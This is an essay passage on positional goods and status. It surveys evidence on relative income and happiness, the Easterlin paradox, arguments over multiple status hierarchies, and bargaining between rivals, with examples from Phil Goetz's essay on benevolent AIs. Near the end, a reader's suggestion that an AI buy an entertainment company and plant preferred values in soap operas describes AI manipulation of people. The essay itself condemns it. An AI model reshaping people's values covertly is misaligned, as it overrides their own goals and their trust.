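Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) compared Americans' happiness with their neighbors' earnings. The World Database of Happiness entry *Luttmer (2005)* lists a sample of 8,944 from a survey of couples between 1987 and 1994. Interviewers questioned the couples twice, about six years apart, and respondents rated how things were "these days" from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Luttmer estimated local earnings from each area's mix of jobs and national pay trends, so that local events affecting both pay and happiness would not bias the comparison.

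Luttmer found that among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same fall in happiness as a similar drop in a person's own income. Taken literally, this implies a degree of positionality close to 1, far above the 0.3 to 0.5 from the imaginary choices. The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison was the cause.

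The estimate is probably too high as a measure of people's goals. People make errors when they report their income, and a single year's income is a poor guide to what they can usually afford. Both problems tend to make a person's own income look less important than it is. Each "neighbourhood" also had at least 100,000 inhabitants, so richer neighbours could have affected happiness through house prices or crowded roads, even if no one compared salaries.

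A Dutch lottery provides a cleaner test because every week it gives money and a car to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that living near winners didn't make people less happy, which Card and colleagues cite as evidence against strong effects of relative income. But people without tickets who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than others without tickets. A neighbour's new car may have given them a goal without making them unhappy. If so, asking them how happy they were would not have revealed it.

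Life satisfaction may depend more on how a person's income ranks than on how far it is from the average. In *Money and happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) used a long-running British survey to predict life satisfaction from a person's income, the average income of a comparison group, and the person's rank in that group. Rank predicted satisfaction, and the other two had no effect once rank was in the model. People also gave more weight to those above them than to those below. A supplementary note, *Additional analyses*, used 86,679 observations, with several from each person, and reached the same conclusion under different statistical assumptions.

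If only rank matters, doubling everyone's income leaves average satisfaction unchanged, because average rank is fixed, like average status in Xiao's model. Science 2.0's *Money Creates Happiness?* quotes the researchers as arguing that "there are fixed amounts of rank in society" and concluding that economic growth might not make people happier.

The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to establish from this kind of data that only rank matters. Within one country, rank is closely tied to income. Someone whose income rises from £20,000 to £30,000 overtakes millions of people, while someone whose income rises from £120,000 to £130,000 overtakes very few. Rank could therefore predict satisfaction well simply because an extra £10,000 is more useful to a poorer person. Ranking people within narrower groups helps, because two people with the same income can then have different ranks, but the data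 can't show what would happen if everyone became much richer.

Life satisfaction is also different from achieving a goal. The highest earner in a group may be dissatisfied because of an illness or a bad marriage, and someone who failed to reach that position may be content. These studies show how people feel about their position, which is evidence about what they want, but they don't record who got what they wanted.

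### Whom people compare themselves with

Most researchers choose a comparison group themselves, because few surveys ask people whom they compare themselves with. Card and colleagues could observe the comparison group more directly. Of the people at one campus who visited the salary website because of the email, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department and 54% looked up people in the campus's other departments. Only about a quarter looked at other campuses or at high-profile employees.

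Professors may compare their pay with a wider group than other staff do. When the researchers used the campus median instead of the department median, professors below it became less satisfied after the email and those above it became more satisfied. Among other staff, the effect on the low-paid was smaller with the campus median than with the department median. This fits how academics work, since a historian may know more about historians elsewhere than about a physicist in the next building.

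Small comparison groups allow more people to come first. If 1,000 employees on a campus compare pay only within departments of 20, there can be 50 top earners instead of one. But the typical employee doesn't rank any higher, because half of each department is still below its median. And if the employees later compare pay across the whole campus, 49 of the 50 lose first place without any change in their pay.

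### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that economic growth doesn't raise average happiness. Within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people. But average happiness in the United States showed no clear upward trend between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes grew considerably. This combination became known as the Easterlin paradox. Card and colleagues note that Easterlin explained it with an earlier theory that people care about relative income.

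The ratio version of the mixed formula sets a person's benefit at ln x − g·ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. If one person's income doubles, that person gains ln 2, or about 0.69. If everyone's income doubles, each person gains only (1 − g) × 0.69. If g is 0.35, that is 0.45, so average happiness should clearly rise with growth. Relative income can explain flat average happiness only if g is close to 1, which is much higher than the surveys of imaginary choices suggest.

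Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using data on many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied on average, and found no sign of an income level beyond which satisfaction stopped rising. A given percentage difference in income went with a similar difference in satisfaction, both between people in the same country and between the averages of different countries.

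This similarity is evidence against a large role for comparison within countries. In the formula, two people in the same country have the same average m, so satisfaction should rise with income by the full amount. Between two countries, m also differs, so average satisfaction should rise by only 1 − g times as much. If the two increases are equal, g is about zero. Stevenson and Wolfers therefore concluded that absolute income plays a clear role and relative income plays a more limited one.

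Their argument has two weak points. Richer countries also tend to have better health and less corrupt governments, which may account for part of their higher satisfaction. And if people compare themselves with the whole world, m is the same in every country, so we can't learn anything about g by comparing countries. Growth in one country would then raise its citizens' satisfaction, but equal growth everywhere might not.

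Testing that possibility requires data on changes over time, and the two sides still disagree about what those data show. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction tended to rise in countries whose economies grew. They attributed the apparent lack of a rise in Japan, a popular example of the paradox, to changes in the wording of its survey. Easterlin and four colleagues replied in 2010 with data from 37 countries. They accepted that happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, but found no relation between growth and happiness over periods of ten years or more. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor later argued that contrary findings often came from short periods or from Eastern European countries recovering from the collapse of communism.

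Both sides now accept that richer people and richer countries are more satisfied at any one time. The United States remains Easterlin's best example, because income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s but average happiness is no higher. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that the country is an exception. Rising inequality may explain part of the exception, because the typical American's income grew more slowly than average income.

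The long-run effect, if it exists, is hard to measure. If doubling everyone's income raises average satisfaction by a quarter of a standard deviation, income growth of 2% a year would raise it by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation per decade, because incomes would take 35 years to double. A change in the wording or order of the questions could easily hide such a small rise, and few countries have asked the same question for 35 years.

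People may also change what they mean by "very happy". Those who answered 7 out of 10 in 1970 and those who answer 7 today may be judging their lives by different standards, much as Adam Smith's labourer judged his shirt by what others wore. Parents in a country that has become richer may be far more likely than their grandparents were to see all their children grow up, an absolute goal that all of them can achieve, and still give the same average answer.

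## Arguments over whether everyone could still be satisfied

In his essay "Human values differ as much as values can differ", Phil Goetz compares two benevolent AIs that each try to give people what they value. The first serves people who want things for their own qualities, such as a garden full of roses. Its job is hard, but the goals themselves don't rule out success. The second serves people who want to be considered better than others. Goetz calls this task impossible, because the AI could hardly raise one person's status without taking the same amount from someone else.

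Goetz took the contrast from the memoirs of two Hollywood celebrities. In his reading, some of the rich people in these memoirs had no particular yacht length in mind and only wanted theirs to be the longest. Readers objected that celebrities are a poor guide to what most people want. This objection weakens his claims about human nature, but his main argument requires only that some people value status for its own sake. He also accepts that nobody's values are purely of one kind.

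If people want status only because it brings them money or company, the AI could provide those directly. Goetz replies that some people keep seeking status even when they could trade it for something else, so saying that these people really want something else denies that they value status. The AI could also teach them to see status as only a means. Goetz might agree that they have picked up a bad habit, but he points out that the AI is supposed to preserve human goals. If its designers let it correct this goal, they need a way to tell which goals it may correct.

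"Impossible" is right if everyone wants first place in a single ranking without ties. Even then, the AI could still be useful, for example by curing people's illnesses without changing their ranks. Goetz also doesn't specify whose judgment counts. If there are 100 judges, 100 different people can each be ranked first, just as each of 100 children can have a mother who thinks that child is the best.

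### A ladder for everyone

The economist David Friedman had already argued in *The Economics of Status* (2006) that status is not zero-sum. As a student at Harvard, he noticed that the few students who put on plays saw themselves as the most important people at the university and everyone else as their audience. The students who ran the political clubs thought the same of themselves and saw everyone else as voters. Friedman admits he is exaggerating, since some students no doubt put themselves at the bottom, but he concludes that Harvard came close to having "everyone at the top of his own ladder", because people disagreed about which ladder mattered.

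In another of his examples, a nurse with a modest position at work is also a king in the Society for Creative Anachronism, a club that re-enacts the Middle Ages. The doctors still outrank him at the hospital, and they lose nothing when he becomes king.

A small example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose Lena, Tom and Priya have these scores in three skills.

| | Piano | Cooking | Chess | Total |
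|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Tom | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Priya | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Lena, Tom and Priya can all succeed if Lena only wants to be the best of the three at the piano, Tom the best at cooking and Priya the best at chess. Their goals are relative, but each is about a different skill.

If all three instead want the highest total, only Priya succeeds. Doubling every score wouldn't change that.

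Wanting the best overall standing doesn't always produce a conflict, because people may disagree about how to add up the skills. For example, each of the three might count their own best skill twice.

| Whose scoring | Lena | Tom | Priya | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's (piano counts twice) | 25 | 18 | 22 | Lena, Priya, Tom |
| Tom's (cooking counts twice) | 21 | 23 | 20 | Tom, Lena, Priya |
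| Priya's (chess counts twice) | 18 | 19 | 26 | Priya, Tom, Lena |

Each now comes first by their own scoring, much like the students at Harvard. But one of the others ranks them second and the other ranks them last, so anyone who wants all three to rank them first will fail. A vote wouldn't settle the matter either, because two of the three people rank Lena above Priya, two rank Priya above Tom, and two rank Tom above Lena. Nobody has the best overall standing if that means beating each of the others in a majority vote.

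The first version of the example works only because each person is best at something different. If Lena were also the best cook, Tom would need something else to be best at. If a fourth person joined and there were still only three skills, at least one of the four would be best at nothing. One of Friedman's readers mentions a related point from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that making people equal in one respect can leave more of them feeling inferior, because they have fewer ways to come first. If everyone became equally good at the piano, Lena would no longer be the best of the three at anything.

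Will Wilkinson makes a similar case to Friedman's, using races as an analogy. Each race has only one winner, but there is no limit on the number of races, and the more there are, the more likely everyone is to find one in which they do well. The political scientist Henry Farrell objects that people also rank the races. An office worker whose colleagues despise him doesn't escape their contempt by excelling at an online game, and a world-class Scrabble player gets far less respect from strangers than a world-class footballer.

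Wilkinson denies that people share such a ranking. He asks whether the American football star Peyton Manning has higher status than the chief justice of the United States, and thinks the question has no answer. He also distinguishes fame from status as people experience it. The star quarterback of a high school in a football-crazy Texas town can feel as important as anyone alive. Manning is a much better player, but this doesn't bother the quarterback because they are never in the same room.

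These hard cases show only that the shared ranking has gaps. If bridges are ranked by both length and width, some pairs can't be compared, but a bridge that is longer and wider than another still ranks above it. Status may work the same way. *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (Kaufman 2018) defends local hierarchies but grants that people whose whole social life is birdwatching still see a senator or a film star as high status. Extra hierarchies can therefore satisfy a quarterback who wants to be the best in town, but not one who wants everybody to look up to him.

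They also help less when people want status for what it brings. One reader told Friedman that a man who loses a woman to a higher-status rival can't easily invent another woman. Friedman conceded that status depends partly on other people's views and affects, for example, how the police treat someone, whatever that person thinks of himself. But he argued that people can still get pleasure from status by paying more attention to the circles in which they have it. That may be true of the pleasure, but a family outbid for a beachfront house still doesn't have the house.

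Another reader accused Friedman of confusing status with self-esteem. He replied that other people's opinions determine a person's status, but that the person has some choice over whose opinions matter. A schoolteacher, for instance, spends much of her time in a room where she is the highest authority. This answers the charge, since the pupils do treat her as the authority. But she can rank highest in the classroom only because the pupils rank below her, though they may have their own hierarchies in the playground.

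### Whether more ladders mean more status

In *Fragmented status doesn't help*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Katja Grace calls the argument from many ladders "very weak". She distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse when they call status "zero-sum": that its total benefit is zero, and that its total benefit is constant. Grace accepts that the total is probably above zero if most people think their own group is better than the others. But it could still be constant, in which case one person could gain only if others lost.

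In her first model, each person puts their own group, or "pond", at the top of the overall ladder. Kaufman describes villages where people do this, ranking every villager above every outsider. If there are ten villages of ten people, the lowest villager has nine people above and 90 below. The average villager has 94.5 people below, compared with 49.5 if all 100 people shared a single ranking. Yet whenever one villager moves up a place, a neighbour moves down one, so the total stays the same.

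In her second model, everyone agrees on the overall ranking but cares mostly about their position within their own pond. Grace accepts that the Queen outranks her but thinks mostly about her position among bloggers. If she rises relative to the other bloggers, they fall relative to her, and the total is again constant.

Grace then finds that whether changing the number of ponds would change the total depends on how people measure status. The table shows this for twelve people who start in one pond and then split into three ponds of four.

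| Measure | One pond of 12 | Three ponds of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people above you | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Average number of people below you | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Average share of the pond below you, counting yourself as half a person | 50% | 50% |
| Range of that share | 4% to 96% | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| People in first place | 1 | 3 |

Splitting a large group into smaller ones, each with its own ranking, helps if people want as few others as possible above them, but hurts if they want as many as possible below them. If they care about how far up the ranking they are, splitting leaves the average unchanged and brings the extremes closer together. Grace suspects that people use some mixture of these measures. The woman who bakes the best rhubarb pie at the State Fair may feel important, but far less so than the president, who is at the top of a much larger group. Grace therefore sees no clear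 reason to expect more groups to produce more status.

Her argument is about the total amount of status, though, and the number of people who achieve a particular goal can change even if that total doesn't. When the pond splits, three people can be first in their pond instead of one. With twelve ponds of one person each, everyone would be first but nobody would be ahead of anyone. That would satisfy people who only want nobody above them, but not people who want to outrank someone.

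Grace also considers people who change ponds, as Wilkinson says he did until he found one where he could excel. The people he left behind have one fewer person below them or a smaller pond, and those he overtakes in the new pond lose rank. This is a good objection to moving into an existing pond, where a newcomer can only take first place from someone else. It is weaker against Friedman, who expects people to create new groups with their own rankings, because founding a group may shrink an old one but doesn't take first place from anyone.

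Grace also assumes in both models that comparison is mutual, so if Lena compares herself with Tom, he compares himself with her on the same scale. This assumption fails when each of the three people cares about a different skill. Lena outranks the other two at the piano, and neither of them minds. Each person has two people below them on the scale they care about, which makes six in total, compared with 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 in a shared ranking.

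The total therefore isn't constant when people care about different comparisons, and it can go down as well as up. If Tom's piano score rose from 3 to 10, Lena would fall to second place, and Tom would gain nothing because he cares only about cooking.

For extra status ladders to help, people also have to stop caring about the ones on which they rank low. Kaufman's model suggests that they don't entirely stop. He thinks of a person's status at a dance as their general status plus their status among dancers, so the local ladder adds to the general one without replacing it. People also can't add up their status from every group they belong to, since a dancer who is also a respected programmer gets credit for both only among people who care about both.

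*Polycentric status contests* (2026) examines whether rich societies will develop more status hierarchies, using a rent-seeking model of how supply responds to the prices of positional goods. The model predicts that markets tend to break up the worst positional goods into competing hierarchies, and the paper argues that governments often prop up hierarchies that have a monopoly. Other forces may also work against this breakup. The internet, for example, helps birdwatchers find one another, but it also lets the best pianist in a small town hear better ones every day.

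### Inferiors, turns, feelings and fixed ranks

Some people may still want to outrank others on a scale that everyone shares. Readers of Goetz's essay suggested that an AI could create robots or simulated characters to fill the lower ranks. One reader proposed two dozen artificial servants for each person, which would put all humans in the top 5% of humanlike beings. The arithmetic is correct, since with 100 people and 2,400 servants, even the lowest-ranking person would come 100th out of 2,500, in the top 4%.

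However, still only five of the 100 people are in the top 5% of humans. Adding the servants therefore replaces the goal of outranking other people with the goal of outranking a mixed population. Someone who mistook the servants for people might be just as happy, but would be wrong to think they had achieved the original goal. And if the servants also wanted to be in the top 5%, 2,375 beings would fail instead of 95.

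Taking turns at the top weakens the goal, because if ten people each spend one year in ten there, they can all be first at some time but none can stay first. Goetz mentions an exotic improvement in which people travel at close to the speed of light, so that their time at the top seems longer to them than their time below. Suppose two people alternate ten-year terms at the top, and whoever is not at the top travels at 87% of the speed of light. Time passes about half as fast for the traveller, who ages about five years per term. Each person then spends about two thirds of their life at the top instead of half.

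At higher speeds the share approaches 100%, so the trips could nearly satisfy two people who care only about how much of their own lives they spend on top. The trips would not help someone who wants to be on top whenever anyone is, because each person still holds the position only half the time as measured by clocks at home.

An AI could also give everyone the feeling of high status directly. One reader argued that people really value feelings such as pride and importance, which don't require anyone else to rank lower. Providing the feeling achieves the goal of people who want only that, since their goal was never relative, but it replaces the goal of people who want the standing itself. One way to tell which they want is to ask whether they would still choose the feeling if they knew they would rank last.

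Goetz rejects this proposal. He argues that if a computer program can be conscious, then what people experience depends on the formal properties of the computations in their heads, including the computations that make up their values. He concludes that removing the zero-sum property from a value would destroy the value.

This seems to be a mistake. Whether two goals conflict depends on how they relate to each other, not on what happens in one person's head. Two people can have the same thoughts and feelings about being first even though only one of them is right. If experience depends only on computation, an AI could give both of them the experience of being first, but it couldn't make both of them first. Goetz is therefore still right about people who want the standing itself.

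Friedman, in *Subjective Status or Fooling Our Genes*, describes a milder habit that people already have: they dwell on the settings in which they rank high and seldom think about the others. He enjoys a little extra status among bridge players, for example, because his brother-in-law is one of the best in the world. Friedman compares the habit to birth control, which lets people enjoy sex without the reproduction it evolved to serve. The habit weakens the goal from ranking high in general to ranking high in some settings. The goal is still relative, and not just a feeling of status, because the standing in his examples is real.

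Another of Goetz's readers worried that powerful people would refuse to help build an AI that gave everyone's wishes equal weight. The reader suggested that the AI satisfy everyone's absolute goals as fully as possible but leave existing ranks unchanged. This would achieve only the positional goals of whoever is already first. Others could still be better off, because general growth helps anyone whose goals are partly absolute. Fixed ranks would also save the resources people now use to compete. But the AI would have to stop anyone from overtaking anyone else, so people who now have a chance of reaching the top would lose it.

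It is unclear how many people would put rank ahead of everything else. In the same discussion, one participant guessed that 75% of people today would say they would rather have been a king in 4000 BC, despite the lack of modern comforts. He thought there was only a 50% chance that the true figure was between 25% and 95%, and others doubted that people who said this would really prefer it. The surveys about imaginary incomes suggest that most people wouldn't put rank ahead of everything else.

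An AI that persuades people to want compatible things replaces their original goals, however gently it does so. One reader suggested that an AI could buy an entertainment company and put the values it preferred into soap operas. Such an AI would be manipulating people instead of serving them, which is what Goetz feared.

A more respectful version draws on coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. One reader argued that a film star who thought this clearly would realise that not everyone can have high status and would settle for a compromise. But understanding a conflict doesn't remove it. If two builders each want only to have the longest bridge, they can't both be satisfied, even if each knows what the other wants.

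The proposal works better for people who wish they cared less about rank. If an AI helps them care less, it serves one of their goals by weakening another. This suggests a partial answer to Goetz's question about which goals an AI may correct, which is that it may correct goals people would rather not have. That answer would not allow the AI to change someone who wants status and is glad to want it. Wilkinson hopes people will make such changes themselves by dropping out of competitions that make them unhappy, although he admits this is hard.

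### What rivals can trade

Agents who can't all get what they want may still prefer a bargain to a fight. But two pure rivals who share a fixed total can't both prefer one. Suppose they share 100 units and each cares only about its lead over the other. As in the contest models, their leads always add up to zero, so any bargain that helped one would hurt the other. The same is true of their chances of coming first, if one of them always does.

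Two agents whose goals are partly absolute may still be unable to bargain. If both want as many of the 100 units as they can get, any extra unit for one comes from the other. They might agree to split the units instead of tossing a coin for all of them, but only if they dislike risk. Otherwise, to bargain they need a way to increase the total or some difference in what they value.

Suppose a joint project would produce 40 extra units, and each agent's benefit is its own gain minus g times the other's. If the second agent gets s units, its benefit is s − g·(40 − s). The second agent therefore benefits only if s is more than 40g/(1 + g), and the first only if s is less than 40/(1 + g).

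| Degree of positionality (g) | Least the second agent would accept | Most the first agent would give | Benefit to each from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that cares partly about comparison may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer. At g = 0.5, an offer of 10 units would reduce the second agent's benefit by 5, because the first agent would get 30. The range of acceptable deals narrows as g rises. At g = 1, an equal split is the only deal that neither agent would oppose, and neither gains from it.

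Agents with purely positional goals can also gain from trade if they care about different positions. Suppose Lena and Priya are equally likely to win their town's piano title and its chess title. Lena values the piano title at 3 and the chess title at 1, while Priya values them at 1 and 3. If both enter both competitions, each expects a benefit of 2. If Lena enters only the piano competition and Priya enters only the chess competition, each gets 3. Neither wins both titles, so each gets less than she originally wanted, but both prefer this bargain to competing.

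If two people both valued the piano title at 3 and the chess title at 1, their benefits would add up to 4 however they divided the titles, and no bargain could help them both. Trade between positional goals therefore depends on people caring about different comparisons, as Friedman's ladders do.

One of Goetz's readers proposed that an AI divide the universe into equal parts, use each part to satisfy one person's goals, and arrange trades between people. Someone who wanted to own at least as much as anyone else would succeed immediately. Someone who wanted to own more than anyone else would start in a tie, but could buy territory from people who cared more about other things. If two people wanted this, they could bid against each other, but only one of them could end up with the most. If they wanted nothing else, neither could offer the other anything that would make up for coming second.
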